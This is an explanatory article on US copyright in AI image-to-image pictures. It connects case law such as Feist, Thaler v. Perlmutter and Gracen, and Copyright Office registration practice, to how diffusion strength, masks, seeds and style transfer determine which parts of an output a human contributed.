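# Copyright in AI Images Made from a Starting Image: What the Human Contribution Can Protect

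## What does copyright ask of a picture made with AI?

In image-to-image generation, a generative model makes a new picture from an existing one, usually with a text prompt as well. The model can turn a sketch into something like a photograph, or a photograph into something like an oil painting. Many people then edit the result. Copyright gives the author of a work the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt it, so it assumes the work has an author. That assumption is hard to apply to an image-to-image picture because a person made some of it and a model made the rest.

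Suppose an artist draws a woman's face in ink and asks an image model to turn the drawing into a photorealistic portrait. The model returns a face with the same tilt of the head and much the same features, but adds skin texture, soft window light and a blurred room in the background. She thinks the eyes look glassy, so she repaints them by hand in an image editor and changes nothing else.

Her portrait has three layers: her drawing, which is the starting image; what the model added in producing the output, the picture it returned; and the eyes she repainted afterward. If a poster company copies the portrait without permission, it takes the drawing, which she owns, and the eyes, which she probably owns if she did enough to them. It is much less clear whether anybody owns the skin and the window light, which the model added. The U.S. Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights,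 would generally say that nobody does.

### Originality, expression and fixation

The Copyright Act of 1976 protects "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression". Originality, authorship and fixation are separate conditions, and a picture has to meet all three.

The leading case on originality is *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), a dispute over telephone listings. Rural, a Kansas phone company, refused to license its white pages to Feist, a publisher compiling a directory of eleven service areas, and Feist took the listings anyway. Rural won in the lower courts but lost in the U.S. Supreme Court. Under Justice O'Connor's *Opinion of the Court*, a work is original if the author created it independently instead of copying it and it shows some minimal creativity. She called the required level of creativity "extremely low", but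 an alphabetical list of names and numbers fell below it. The Court also gave Rural no credit for the labour of compiling the list, so someone who spends a week getting a picture from a model cannot claim copyright on the basis of that time alone.

The ink drawing passes this test easily. Painting new irises, lids and highlights would very likely pass too, but slightly brightening the whites of the eyes probably would not. *Feist* also limits copyright to the parts of a work that are original to the person claiming it, so each layer of the portrait has to be considered separately, and being the author of the eyes does not give someone copyright in the surrounding skin.

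Copyright protects expression but not ideas. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any idea, concept or method, however an author describes or illustrates it, and courts treat a general artistic style in much the same way. A woman tilting her head is an idea and photorealism is a style, so another artist may draw such a woman just as realistically. The first artist owns her particular execution, including the contours, the shape of the jaw and the weight of the line. The rule limits protection most in the middle layer, because an artist who asks for a photorealistic portrait supplies a subject and a style, while the model produces the actual pores and shadows.

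Fixation is the easy condition to meet. A work is fixed once it exists in a form stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it for more than a moment, such as ink on paper or a saved image file. The statutory definition also requires that the author do or authorize the fixing, so saving an image that has no author does not give it one. When the Office examined an AI-assisted picture by the artist Jason Allen, it asked for both the image he had accepted from the model and the version after his edits, so our artist should keep her drawing, the untouched output and the final portrait as separate files.

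### The human author

American courts first had to distinguish the author from the machine in a case about a camera. Napoleon Sarony photographed Oscar Wilde in 1882, and a lithographic company sold copies. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) recounts the company's defence that photographs are made by a camera, not an author. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), holding that Congress could protect photographs so far as they represent the author's "original intellectual conceptions". It found Sarony's conceptions in how he posed Wilde, chose the costume and draperies and arranged the light. The Court defined an author as the one "to whom anything owes its origin".

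Both sides of the AI dispute can use this case. Sarony won even though a camera formed the image. Allen makes a version of this argument, pointing out that photographers keep their copyright even when chance shapes the result. The Office relies on a different part of the opinion, which describes an author giving visible form to a mental conception, and asks whether the user or the model determined what the picture looks like. Sarony arranged the light on Wilde, while our artist did not arrange the window light on her portrait. That is a real difference, although the Court in 1884 did not have to consider a device that generates the lighting.

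The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to let a monkey claim copyright in photographs it had taken. The same court's earlier decision in *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997) is more instructive here. It concerned a book whose words, according to its publishers, came from spiritual beings. The court protected the human selection and arrangement of the revelations, but not the revelations themselves. Copyright can therefore protect the human contribution to a work without covering the rest.

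The first appellate ruling on AI came in a suit by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler. He built a system he called the Creativity Machine and applied to register a picture it had generated, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming the machine as author and himself as owner. The Office refused, a district court upheld the refusal, and on 18 March 2025 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, affirmed. The Act does not define "author", so Judge Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, worked from the provisions around the word:

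- Copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, which presupposes someone able to own property.
- It generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years.
- An author's widow, widower or children can inherit certain rights.
- A transfer of ownership needs the owner's signature.
- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions.
- Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that people own, maintain and repair.

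Millett conceded that none of these provisions is decisive on its own. For example, copyright protected books by married women in the nineteenth century, even though the law barred those women from owning the copyrights. She relied instead on how the provisions fit together and on history. The Office had adopted an explicit human-author rule in 1973, and she inferred that Congress accepted that reading when it used the word "author" again in 1976.

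So a machine cannot be the author. The court did not decide how much a human must contribute, because Thaler had told the Office that the machine worked autonomously. When he later argued that he was himself the author because he had built and used the machine, the court held that he had given up that argument. Millett wrote that works made with AI can have copyright if their author is human, and she described that human as "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". That phrase does not establish that our artist has copyright in the whole portrait, since the opinion goes on to call disputes over the size of the AI contribution "neither here nor there". The court also declined to decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, and so left open whether Congress could extend copyright to machines.

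No judge on the full D.C. Circuit asked for a vote on rehearing *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to take the case, without comment, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. That refusal is not a ruling on the merits. The D.C. Circuit's decision binds federal trial courts in Washington, but courts elsewhere can choose whether to follow it. A commentary on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, welcomed the result but predicted that it would have little practical effect. That seems right, because few applicants will deny, as Thaler did, any creative part in their own picture.

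### Registration and the disclaimer

Our artist owns the copyright in her drawing as soon as the ink is on the paper, without having to apply for it. Registration is a public record of her claim. She mainly needs it if somebody copies the work, because the author of a US work must generally register it before suing for infringement, and a pending application is not enough. A suit against OpenAI in a California federal court failed because the plaintiff had no registration certificate, according to internetcases, in *Infringement case against OpenAI failed because there was no copyright registration*. If an owner registers before publication or within five years after it, courts treat the certificate as initial proof that the copyright is valid. An owner who registers late usually loses the chance of statutory damages (sums a court can award without proof of actual loss) and attorney's fees.

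The U.S. Copyright Office registers pictures that contain AI material, but only for the human part. In February 2023 it reviewed *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with human-written text and images from the AI service Midjourney. It accepted the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but excluded the individual images. Its general guidance, published a month later, compares a person who only types a prompt to a client who tells a commissioned artist what to depict and leaves the artist to decide how. Where the model determines the expressive elements, the Office treats them as having no human author. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), a later study by the Office, adds that people keep the copyright in their own works where these remain perceptible in an output.

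The guidance requires applicants to disclose AI-generated content and briefly explain what the human author contributed. They must also disclaim, meaning exclude from the claim, any AI-generated content that is more than *de minimis* (trifling). The Office sets no percentage for this threshold. Its nearest comparison is the existing rule that an applicant need not disclaim brief quotations or short phrases from earlier works. The AI-generated skin, light and background fill most of our artist's portrait, so she would have to disclaim them.

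She would use the Standard Application because the Office's other forms have no field for exclusions. Under "Author Created" she might enter "ink drawing and hand-painted eyes", assuming she has not already published or registered the drawing. Under "Material Excluded" she might enter "photorealistic rendering generated by artificial intelligence". She should not list the model or the company that provides it as a co-author. If she is unsure what to write, she may state that the picture contains AI-generated material, and the Office will contact her.

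An applicant who left this out can add a note to a pending application or file a supplementary registration to correct a finished one. Otherwise, the Office may cancel the registration if it learns that the application omitted essential information. A court may also disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the truth would have led to a refusal. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Filings Under Section 411* explains that the court must ask the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, whether the truth would have had that effect. An honest mistake is less risky, because the Supreme Court in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022) required actual awareness of the inaccuracy or wilful blindness to it.

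Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with more than 600 prompts to Midjourney, then revised the image in Photoshop. The U.S. Copyright Office found new creative authorship in his revisions and offered to register them if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. He declined, and the Office refused to register any of the work. The Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls this a problem of Allen's own making and notes that applicants must also disclaim public-domain material and other people's work. It adds that the Office has registered thousands of works created using AI. The disclaimer rule does apply generally, but if a picture is mostly the model's rendering, a registration that excludes the rendering may leave out much of what someone would want to copy.

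### Office decisions and court judgments

Most of the detailed American rules on AI pictures come from the Copyright Office, whose decisions have a narrower effect than a court's. If an examiner refuses an application, the applicant can ask the registration staff to reconsider, and then the Office's Review Board, whose decision is final within the agency. That decision determines whether she gets a certificate, but it cannot end an existing copyright, because copyright does not depend on registration.

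She can then go to court in two ways. She can sue the Office under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside agency action that is arbitrary, capricious or contrary to law. Thaler and Allen both did this. Or she can sue someone who copied the picture. Section 411(a) allows an infringement suit after a refusal if she notifies the Register, who may join the case to argue whether the picture can be registered.

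Judges do not have to accept the Office's reading of the statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told them to use their own judgment, and the *Thaler* court did so. The government accepts this in its brief against Allen, but argues that courts should still defer to the Office when it applies a settled standard to the facts of one application. If the judge agrees, Allen could lose without the court deciding for itself how much human contribution is enough. A win might also leave that question open. *Copyrighting AI and Art* (IP & Media Law Updates, 2026) points out that the court might only order the Office to reexamine the facts more carefully.

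Allen's suit was still pending in July 2026, when Romano Law discussed it in *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). Ankit Sahni filed a second suit in California on 8 May 2026, and his position is closer to our artist's. He had an AI tool render his own photograph of a sunset in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, so part of the image the Office refused to register came from his own work.

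## How does a diffusion model rework a starting image?

Many tools that turn one picture into another are diffusion models. In training, engineers add random static, called noise, to millions of pictures, and the model learns to predict that noise so that software can subtract it. A trained model can start with pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new picture appears.

Image-to-image generation begins this process with the starting image plus added noise, instead of pure noise. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, using crude paintings made of a few coloured strokes. Models trained only on ordinary photographs turned the strokes into believable bedrooms and churches. Stable Diffusion's standard image-to-image software uses the same mechanism, according to *Image-to-image*, a manual page from Hugging Face, which distributes the software.

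### Encoding, adding noise and denoising

Suppose our artist uploads her ink drawing to Stable Diffusion with the prompt "photorealistic portrait, soft window light". The software works in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the drawing into a smaller grid of numbers. For a picture 512 pixels square, the grid has 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each. *ID-Booth* (2025), a paper on generating faces, explains that working on this grid is much more efficient than working on pixels.
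2. The software adds noise to the grid. The strength setting fixes how much.
3. The model removes the noise in stages. A text encoder has turned the prompt into numbers, and these influence every prediction the model makes about what to remove.
4. A decoder turns the cleaned grid back into pixels, which gives the output.

The model adds most of the new content in step 3. Where noise has hidden the cheek in the drawing, the model fills in a cheek that fits both the prompt and the remaining traces of the drawing.

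The mixture at the end of step 2 follows a simple formula:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · noise

Here x₀ is the encoded starting image and xₜ is the mixture after t noising steps. "Noise" is a grid of the same size, filled with random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. aₜ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as t rises, so the starting image fades while the noise grows. The model's designers fix aₜ in advance through a noise schedule, which gives each step k a small noise rate βₖ. aₜ is the product (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βₜ). The original Stable Diffusion schedule has 1,000 steps, and β rises from 0.00085 to 0.012, with its square root increasing evenly.

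Strength sets the value of t, so a strength of 0.5 adds 500 steps' worth of noise. The first 500 factors multiply to about 0.277. The starting image's weight is the square root of that, 0.53, and the noise's weight is the square root of 1 − 0.277, or 0.85. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Strength | aₜ | Weight of starting image | Weight of noise | What usually survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
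| 0.3 | 0.592 | 0.77 | 0.64 | Composition, contours, colours and most shading; fine texture changes |
| 0.5 | 0.277 | 0.53 | 0.85 | Composition, large shapes and main colour areas; facial features may shift |
| 0.75 | 0.057 | 0.24 | 0.97 | Rough layout and broad areas of colour and tone; the subject itself may change |

In practice the software takes fewer, larger steps. The tutorial *How img2img Diffusion Works* (McCormick, 2022) gives the example of a 50-step run at strength 0.8, in which the software adds 40 steps of noise and the model then removes them. This rounding shifts the weights slightly.

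### What survives at each strength

At 0.75, the noise outweighs the drawing four to one, but large features survive because the noise at each position is independent and so averages out over an area. Across a patch of 100 positions, about a sixth of the picture's width on each side, the average noise shrinks to about a tenth of its original size, or 0.1, while an area of even tone keeps its full weight of 0.24. A mass of dark hair can therefore still be detected as a dark region. An eyelash covers too few positions for the averaging to help, so the model has to generate a new one.

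Meng and colleagues measured this trade-off. As they added more noise, the outputs looked more like real photographs by a standard statistical score, but their pixels differed more from the strokes. Settings from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for reasonable inputs, while a plain white image needed much more noise before anything realistic appeared. A guide from Replicate, a company that hosts image models, suggests 0.5 to 0.75. One example in the guide starts from a photograph of a cat with the prompt "a rainbow coloured tiger", and at 0.95 the animal has plainly become a tiger.

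Even at a strength of 1, the starting image may still influence the output. Hugging Face says this setting "essentially ignores image", but McCormick tried it on a painting of an airship station and could still find traces of the original. The model put a new airship where the old one had been and mountain peaks in place of a clock and pillar, and the sky kept roughly its shape. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (2023) points out that Stable Diffusion's noise schedule stops well short of pure noise, which explains the traces. By the formula above, the starting image still has a weight of about 0.07 at the last step, enough to pass on a hint of the layout but hardly any detail.

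Low settings are useful for finishing an existing picture. *BLK-Assist* (Grimes and Harrison, 2026) describes enlarging the artist Adam Dryden's work to mural size with a model trained on his drawings and scans. A first pass at 0.25 to 0.37 added hand-drawn texture, a second at 0.17 to 0.23 refined it, and an optional third at 0.13 to 0.17 steadied the edges.

Our artist has a harder job because her drawing is mostly white paper. At a strength of 0.3, she would probably get back a slightly smoother ink drawing. She needs a high strength to get skin and a blurred room, but that can also change the jaw and eyes she drew. McCormick had a related problem with doodles, where the model did not fill in a background that the user had left blank. If our artist's portrait kept much the same features as her drawing, she may have tried many times or used one of the methods described below.

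### Why the weights do not measure authorship

The squares of the two weights, 0.77 and 0.64, add up to one and describe how much of the variation in the mixture comes from each source. The weights themselves add up to more than one, so a weight of 0.77 does not mean a 77% human contribution.

The weights also describe the mixture before the model processes it. The noise has a weight of 0.64 in that mixture, but the model replaces it with detail in the finished picture. The formula doesn't measure how much detail the model adds or whether anybody would find it creative. At strength 0.3, a blank sheet of paper, a stranger's photograph and our artist's drawing would all get a weight of 0.77.

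A given strength also has different effects in different models. Meng and colleagues used a setting of 0.5 for their bedroom pictures, but their schedule adds noise faster than Stable Diffusion's, and its constants give the starting image a weight of about 0.28. Stable Diffusion gives the starting image that weight at a strength of about 0.7. A strength value in a registration application would therefore be of little use unless the applicant also named the model. Comparing the starting image with the output is much more informative, because a single surviving contour may contain most of the artist's expression.

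### Outlines, masks and reference images

The strength setting affects contour, colour and texture together. Other methods let the user preserve one of these and leave the others free to change.

ControlNet, a 2023 add-on for Stable Diffusion, works from a map that software extracts from the starting image, such as an outline map, which records edges, or a depth map, which records how far away each part of the scene is. A trainable copy of part of the model processes the map and guides the original model, which stays unchanged, at each denoising step. With an outline map, our artist could begin from pure noise and still keep the line of her jaw, but the model would have to supply the colour and light because the map contains neither. A depth map fixes the arrangement of forms in space but puts less constraint on lines drawn on a surface, such as an eyebrow.

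A similar result is possible without extra training. *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Features for Text-Driven Image-to-Image Translation* (2022) takes internal features that the model computes from a guide image and uses them when generating the new one. The new image keeps the guide image's layout, and sketches and rough drawings can be turned into realistic images. *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2023) guides generation with other kinds of information, including a map of regions, the positions of objects, a person's face or a sample of style. In one example, it used the same region map to guide pictures of a hound on snow, under water and as an oil painting.

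In inpainting, the user marks an area with a mask and the model regenerates only that area. Meng and colleagues describe a method in which, at every denoising step, the software overwrites everything outside the mask with the original picture plus the amount of noise that belongs to that step. The noise falls to zero by the end, so the original comes back intact. In models that use an encoder and decoder, the conversion can still alter pixels slightly, and some tools paste the original pixels back in afterward. Inside the mask, the surroundings and the prompt constrain the result but do not determine it. Replicate notes that a strength of 1 produces completely new content there, and Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* describes a newer inpainting model, Flux Fill, that needs no strength setting. If our artist had masked the glassy eyes and asked for better ones, she would have chosen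 where to make the change, and the model would have drawn the new irises. Instead she repainted them by hand, so she both chose the area and drew the irises, which matters for copyright in edits.

Reference-image conditioning keeps the subject but can discard the composition. *InstantID* (2024) uses a face-recognition model to reduce a single photograph of a face to a list of numbers representing the person's identity, which then guide the model as it generates new pictures in other poses and styles. The person stays recognisable, but the new pictures may lose the original's framing, lighting and facial expression. Those are the choices a photographer makes, so a strong likeness between the faces is weak evidence that a new picture retains the photographer's creative expression.

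### Instruction-based editors

With the editors that became common in 2025 and 2026, a user supplies a picture and describes the change in ordinary language. Together AI, another hosting company, lists FLUX.1 Kontext, FLUX.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image among the models that accept pictures this way. The FLUX models take an encoded version of the starting image as input alongside the prompt, so they do not have to begin from a noised copy of it.

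Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, says that users direct edits in FLUX.2 through the prompt alone, with no editing mode, mask or strength setting. One of its examples changes a single bird in a flock by naming the bird's position and the new colour. FLUX.2 can also combine up to eight pictures. In another example, the user supplies pictures of a bathtub, a sample of coffee and a person, and asks for the person to sit in the tub full of coffee.

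These editors can follow quite specific instructions. A user who asks for one red bird on the left decides more of the picture than someone who asks for a photorealistic portrait, but still does not decide how the feathers catch the light. Parts of the starting image are less certain to survive than with a mask, because the model regenerates the whole picture and may alter parts the user did not mention. Black Forest Labs advises users to check the result when exact colours or unchanged pixels matter. Our artist should check the result against her drawing, since the software shows no number for how much of it remains.

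### Neural style transfer

Neural style transfer takes a base image and a style image and produces a new picture with the content of the first and the look of the second. Unlike a diffusion model, it doesn't add or remove noise. Golnaz Ghiasi and colleagues at Google published an influential version in 2017, and RAGHAV, the app Sahni used for his *Starry Night* picture, is built on that version.

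The method uses a network already trained to recognise objects. The responses of its deeper layers to objects and their arrangement represent content. The way its responses vary together, regardless of where they occur in the picture, represents style, including brushwork and palette. Training adjusts a second network to produce pictures that match the base image in content and the style image in style. Ghiasi's team added a further network that predicts the settings needed to imitate a given painting, even one that was not in the training data. The finished system can restyle a photograph in a single pass.

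According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023), the user of RAGHAV supplies the two images and a number that sets the amount of style. That number is unrelated to noise, so the table of weights above does not apply to it. There is no text prompt and usually no random element, so the same inputs should give the same picture. The output normally keeps the base image's layout and main shapes. The network determines how van Gogh's swirls bend around a particular roof.

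### The random seed

Diffusion uses random noise, which the software generates from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same noise, so a user who repeats a run with the same model, starting image, prompt, settings and seed will normally get the same output, although a change of hardware or software version can change the result. Hugging Face provides a setting for making outputs reproducible.

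A different seed can change the picture a good deal. *Guided Image Synthesis via Initial Image Editing in Diffusion Model* (2023) found that a given grid of noise tends toward particular shapes and arrangements even before the prompt is applied. In one test, the prompt called for two objects and the model drew three. Replacing the noise in the region of the third object removed it. The same method repaired an image of a horse with three forelegs. Those experiments used text prompts without a starting image. In image-to-image generation, the seed should matter more as strength rises, because noise makes up more of the mixture and the drawing constrains the result less.

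The seed lets our artist repeat a result, but that does not mean she chose it. If she types 4172, she cannot know that it will put a highlight on the left cheek until she runs the model, and running it again will reproduce a highlight she never planned. She might make fifteen versions and keep the best one, as McCormick did with the airship station, but then she has picked among finished pictures.

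The seed is still worth saving, along with the prompt, settings and model version, because with all of them she could recreate the untouched output if she lost the file. The seed may also be identifiable from the picture itself. Xu, Zhang and Shi (2025), in *Detecting Origin Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, studied images from 12 generators and found the seed highly detectable.

### Tracing and measuring the human contribution

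Someone who has both the starting image and the output can compare them to see what the model changed. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) automates this comparison to improve the training of other AI models. It computes the difference between the two images at each pixel, picks a threshold, and treats pixels whose difference exceeds it as changed and the rest as retained. This suits a photograph in which a model has replaced only the background. It would mislead in our artist's case, because turning white paper into skin changes nearly every pixel inside the face, even if the model follows her contours exactly.

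When only the edited picture is available, *X-Edit* (Bazyleva, Bonettini and Bharaj, 2025) tries to locate the edited regions by running a diffusion model in reverse on the finished image. Finding the starting image itself is a separate problem. Software for detecting ordinary copies is designed for crops and filters, and it mostly fails once a diffusion model has redrawn the picture. Comparing the encoded forms of the pictures works much better. With a learned adjustment for what models typically change, this method can pick the right original from a million candidates more than four times in five. It assumes the model began from a noised copy, so it may fail on outputs from instruction-based editors. It also works only if the original is in the collection being searched, and it doesn't show how much of the original remains.

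Other researchers try to recover the user's prompt from the finished image. *AngelFingerprint* (Kung, Waseda and colleagues, 2026) alters an editing model so that every picture it produces carries a hidden trace of the prompt. Its detector picked the right prompt out of 200 candidates 86% of the time, compared with 20% for a method that tries to infer the prompt from an unmarked image. This could help settle a dispute over what a user asked for. But it works only on images from a model altered in this way, and a recovered prompt does not show who drew the starting image.

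The most direct attempt to put a number on human contribution deals with text. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, start from how surprising an output is to a language model. They measure this once without the human's input, written I(y), and once with it, written I(y|x). The human contribution is the share of the surprise that the input removes:

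φ = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

If a poem carries 1,000 bits of surprise on its own and 400 once the model has seen the human's draft, φ is 0.6.

The test of the measure used 2,000 texts each from paper abstracts, news, patent abstracts and poems. Language models produced new versions from the full text, a summary, a title or, except for poems, just a subject. The score fell as the input shrank, as it should. Human annotators compared 1,500 pairs of cases whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and the measure agreed with them on 95.93%. This selection left out the closest cases, which are the most likely to end up in a dispute, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds.

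Xie and colleagues warn that their framework may not apply directly to images, and that information is not the same as creativity or originality. The difference matters for copyright because someone who feeds in a long passage by another writer would score highly without having written any of it. The formula also leaves out what people do after the model has finished, including editing and selection, so an equivalent score for pictures would not count our artist's repainted eyes.

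### Who determines what

The table shows how each method typically behaves, though any single output may differ. "Starting image" means that the person who made that image determined the feature. "Model" includes cases where the prompt asks for something general, such as soft window light, and the model supplies the details.

| Method | Composition | Contour | Colour | Texture | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
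| Strength about 0.3 | Starting image | Starting image | Starting image | Both | Starting image |
| Strength about 0.5 | Starting image | Both | Mostly starting image | Mostly model | Both |
| Strength about 0.75 | Both | Mostly model | Both | Model | Mostly model |
| Outline conditioning | Starting image | Starting image | Model | Model | Model |
| Depth conditioning | Starting image | Both | Model | Model | Model |
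| Inpainting, outside the mask | Starting image | Starting image | Starting image | Starting image | Starting image |
| Inpainting at full strength, inside the mask | User places the mask; model does the rest | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| Face-reference conditioning | Model | Facial features from the reference; otherwise model | Model | Model | Model |
| Instruction-based editor | Mostly starting image, unless the instruction changes it | Mostly starting image, unless the instruction changes it | Depends on the instruction | Model in changed areas | Depends on the instruction |
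| Neural style transfer | Starting image | Mostly starting image | Style image, as the model applies it | Style image, as the model applies it | Both |

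## When does a derivative work earn its own copyright?

Under US law, a work based on an existing one is a derivative work. Its maker gets her own copyright if she adds enough original expression, but that copyright covers only what she added. Judges had to separate new material from borrowed material long before diffusion models existed, because engravers who copied paintings, toy makers who copied cartoons and photographers who took pictures of other people's toys all claimed copyright in the results.

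### Sections 101 and 103(b)

Section 101 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code defines a derivative work as "a work based upon one or more preexisting works". This includes translations, film versions, art reproductions, abridgments and any other form in which a work may be "recast, transformed, or adapted". Revisions, annotations and similar changes also count if, taken as a whole, they amount to an original work of authorship. Each version is a separate work, so an ink drawing and a later coloured version of it are two works, even if the same artist made both.

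Under section 103(b), the copyright in a derivative work "extends only to the material contributed by the author of such work." It does not change the scope, duration, ownership or subsistence (existence) of any copyright in the older material. For example, someone who translates a French novel into English owns the copyright in her English wording. That copyright does not widen what the novelist can forbid, lengthen the novel's copyright term, make the translator an owner of the novel or revive an expired copyright in it.

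Copyright in a new version covers only what the later author added, and it doesn't affect whether the older material is under copyright or in the public domain. The House Judiciary Committee thought people commonly misunderstood this point and explained it in *Copyright Law Revision* (1976), its report on the bill. The U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright* (1994) reprints that explanation.

The committee also distinguished compilations, which are made by selecting and arranging existing material, from derivative works, which are made by changing it. A derivative work must be based on the kind of work copyright can cover, even if that work was never copyrighted. An engraving of a Rembrandt is therefore a derivative work, but a drawing of a mountain is not.

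Authors Alliance's *Turtles All The Way Down (Sec. 103)* (2026) describes the result as "layers of copyright". The statute does not specify how much a later author must add to create a new layer. Judges worked that out in cases about particular objects, and four of the six main cases predate *Feist*, in which the Supreme Court restated the originality test.

### Mezzotints and a plastic bank

Alfred Bell, a British print company, had three engravers make eight mezzotints of old master paintings. To make a mezzotint, an engraver roughens a metal plate so that it prints black, then scrapes it smoother wherever the picture should be lighter. A lithographer and a dealer copied the mezzotints and sold the copies as colour prints, according to Judge Smith's trial court opinion in *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc.* (1947).

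On appeal, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held in *Alfred Bell & Co. Ltd. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc.* (1951) that a later author need only contribute more than a "merely trivial" variation, something recognizably "his own". Judge Frank, writing for the court, rejected the defendants' arguments that copyright, like a patent, requires real inventiveness and that nobody could claim copyright in a reproduction of a public-domain painting. He pointed out that the Constitution distinguishes authors from inventors, and that the first Congress gave copyright to maps, which need no great novelty.

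The engravers had done that, because an engraver cannot reproduce brushstrokes and has to choose the lines and dots that will give each degree of light and shade. There was also evidence that these engravers had not tried to imitate the paintings exactly. The defendants had therefore infringed by copying the mezzotints, although they could have made their own prints from the paintings.

Frank added that the copyrights would be valid even if the engravers had departed from the paintings by accident. Bad eyesight or a clap of thunder might produce a sufficient variation, which the author could then adopt as his own. In a footnote he retold Plutarch's story of a painter who could not get the foam on a horse's mouth right, threw his sponge at the painting in a rage and got the effect he wanted. Frank did not need this point to reach the result, given the evidence about the engravers' intentions.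 His examples also involved people working by hand, and a model's accidents are a harder case.

Twenty-five years later the same court considered a much closer copy. Mechanical coin banks in which Uncle Sam drops a coin into a carpetbag go back at least to 1886, and their design had long been in the public domain. In 1974 Jeffrey Snyder took a cast metal bank to Hong Kong and had a plastic version made for the American Bicentennial. The plastic bank was nine inches tall instead of eleven, and its umbrella was part of the figure, which avoided a separate mould. The eagle on the base held leaves instead of arrows because arrows did not reproduce well in small plastic. The model took about two days to make.

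Snyder registered a copyright and recorded it with the Customs Service. L. Batlin & Son, a rival novelty company, then found that Customs objected to Batlin's plastic banks and, by Batlin's account, was also refusing entry to cast iron ones. Batlin sued, and the trial judge ordered Snyder to cancel the Customs record and stop enforcing the copyright while the case continued. Judge Oakes (1976) upheld the order for a 6–3 majority of the full Second Circuit in *L. Batlin & Son, Inc. v. Jeffrey Snyder*.

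Oakes required "at least some substantial variation", beyond the trivial changes that might come with a move to another medium. Snyder's changes were tiny and mostly made the bank easier to manufacture, and the skill needed to make the plastic moulds did not make up for how small the changes were. Oakes also worried that copyright in minuscule variations would let copiers harass others who used the same public-domain work. The trouble over the iron banks suggests his worry was realistic.

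Judge Meskill dissented because he thought the new sculpting and the many small differences in the face, clothes and proportions were together enough. He argued that Snyder's reasons for making them should not matter, since *Alfred Bell* allowed copyright even in accidental changes. The copyright would stop people only from copying Snyder's own figure. In principle that addresses the majority's concern, but an importer whose goods are stuck at the border may not have time to prove which bank its manufacturer copied. The majority's ruling was provisional, because the appeals court was reviewing only whether the trial judge had abused his discretion in issuing the order.

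### Wind-up toys and a painting of Dorothy

In the next two cases the older work was still under copyright. Tomy made three-inch wind-up figures of Mickey Mouse, Donald Duck and Pluto. Durham, which also had Disney's permission to use the characters, copied Tomy's toys and sold almost indistinguishable figures. In *Durham Industries, Inc. v. Tomy Corporation*, Meskill (1980), this time writing for a unanimous court, held that Tomy had no copyright in its figures. Turning the characters into plastic toys took manufacturing skill, but Meskill found nothing in the toys that was recognizably Tomy's own.

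He gave two limits on copyright in a derivative work. The new material must be more than trivial, and the protection must reflect how much the work relies on older material, without affecting the older copyright. The second limit matters because courts often infer copying when the defendant had access to the earlier work and the two works are substantially similar. Suppose Disney licensed a third toy maker that had seen Tomy's Mickey. The new toy would look like Tomy's because both looked like Disney's. To feel safe from a lawsuit, the third company would have to change Mickey's appearance, and Disney would lose some of its freedom to license its own character, which section 103(b) forbids.

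Jorie Gracen's case was harder, because her picture did differ from its source. MGM had licensed the Bradford Exchange to make collectors' plates based on *The Wizard of Oz*. Bradford gave several artists photographs from the film and invited them to paint Judy Garland as Dorothy. It wanted the artists' own interpretations, but Dorothy had to be "very recognizable as everybody's Judy/Dorothy". Gracen, who worked in Bradford's order-processing department, won the competition but refused to sign the contract because she disliked it. Bradford then hired another painter, James Auckland, and gave him her painting with instructions to "clean it up".

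Gracen registered her painting and sued. In *Gracen v. Bradford Exchange*, Judge Posner (1983), writing for the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, ruled against her because a derivative work had to be "substantially different from the underlying work" to earn its own copyright. He conceded that her painting differed perceptibly from the photograph. The painting's background was also different, but he gave her no credit for it because it came from the film set.

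Posner thought a demanding originality test would prevent disputes over which work an artist had copied. Suppose artist A paints a slightly altered *Mona Lisa* and later sues artist B, who has also painted one. B says he copied Leonardo. If A's version is very close to the original, B's will resemble both, and a court will struggle to tell which one he used. Posner applied the test only to derivative works, so Gracen could have had copyright in an equally faithful portrait of Garland painted from life.

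The concern is reasonable, but it applies poorly to Gracen's painting, because there was much better evidence of copying than a resemblance between two Dorothys. The court had to assume that Auckland's plate was a copy of the painting, and Auckland testified that Bradford had given him the painting to improve. Gracen's drawings of other characters illustrate the problem better, because they looked like both the film photographs and Auckland's plates, although Auckland had never seen the drawings.

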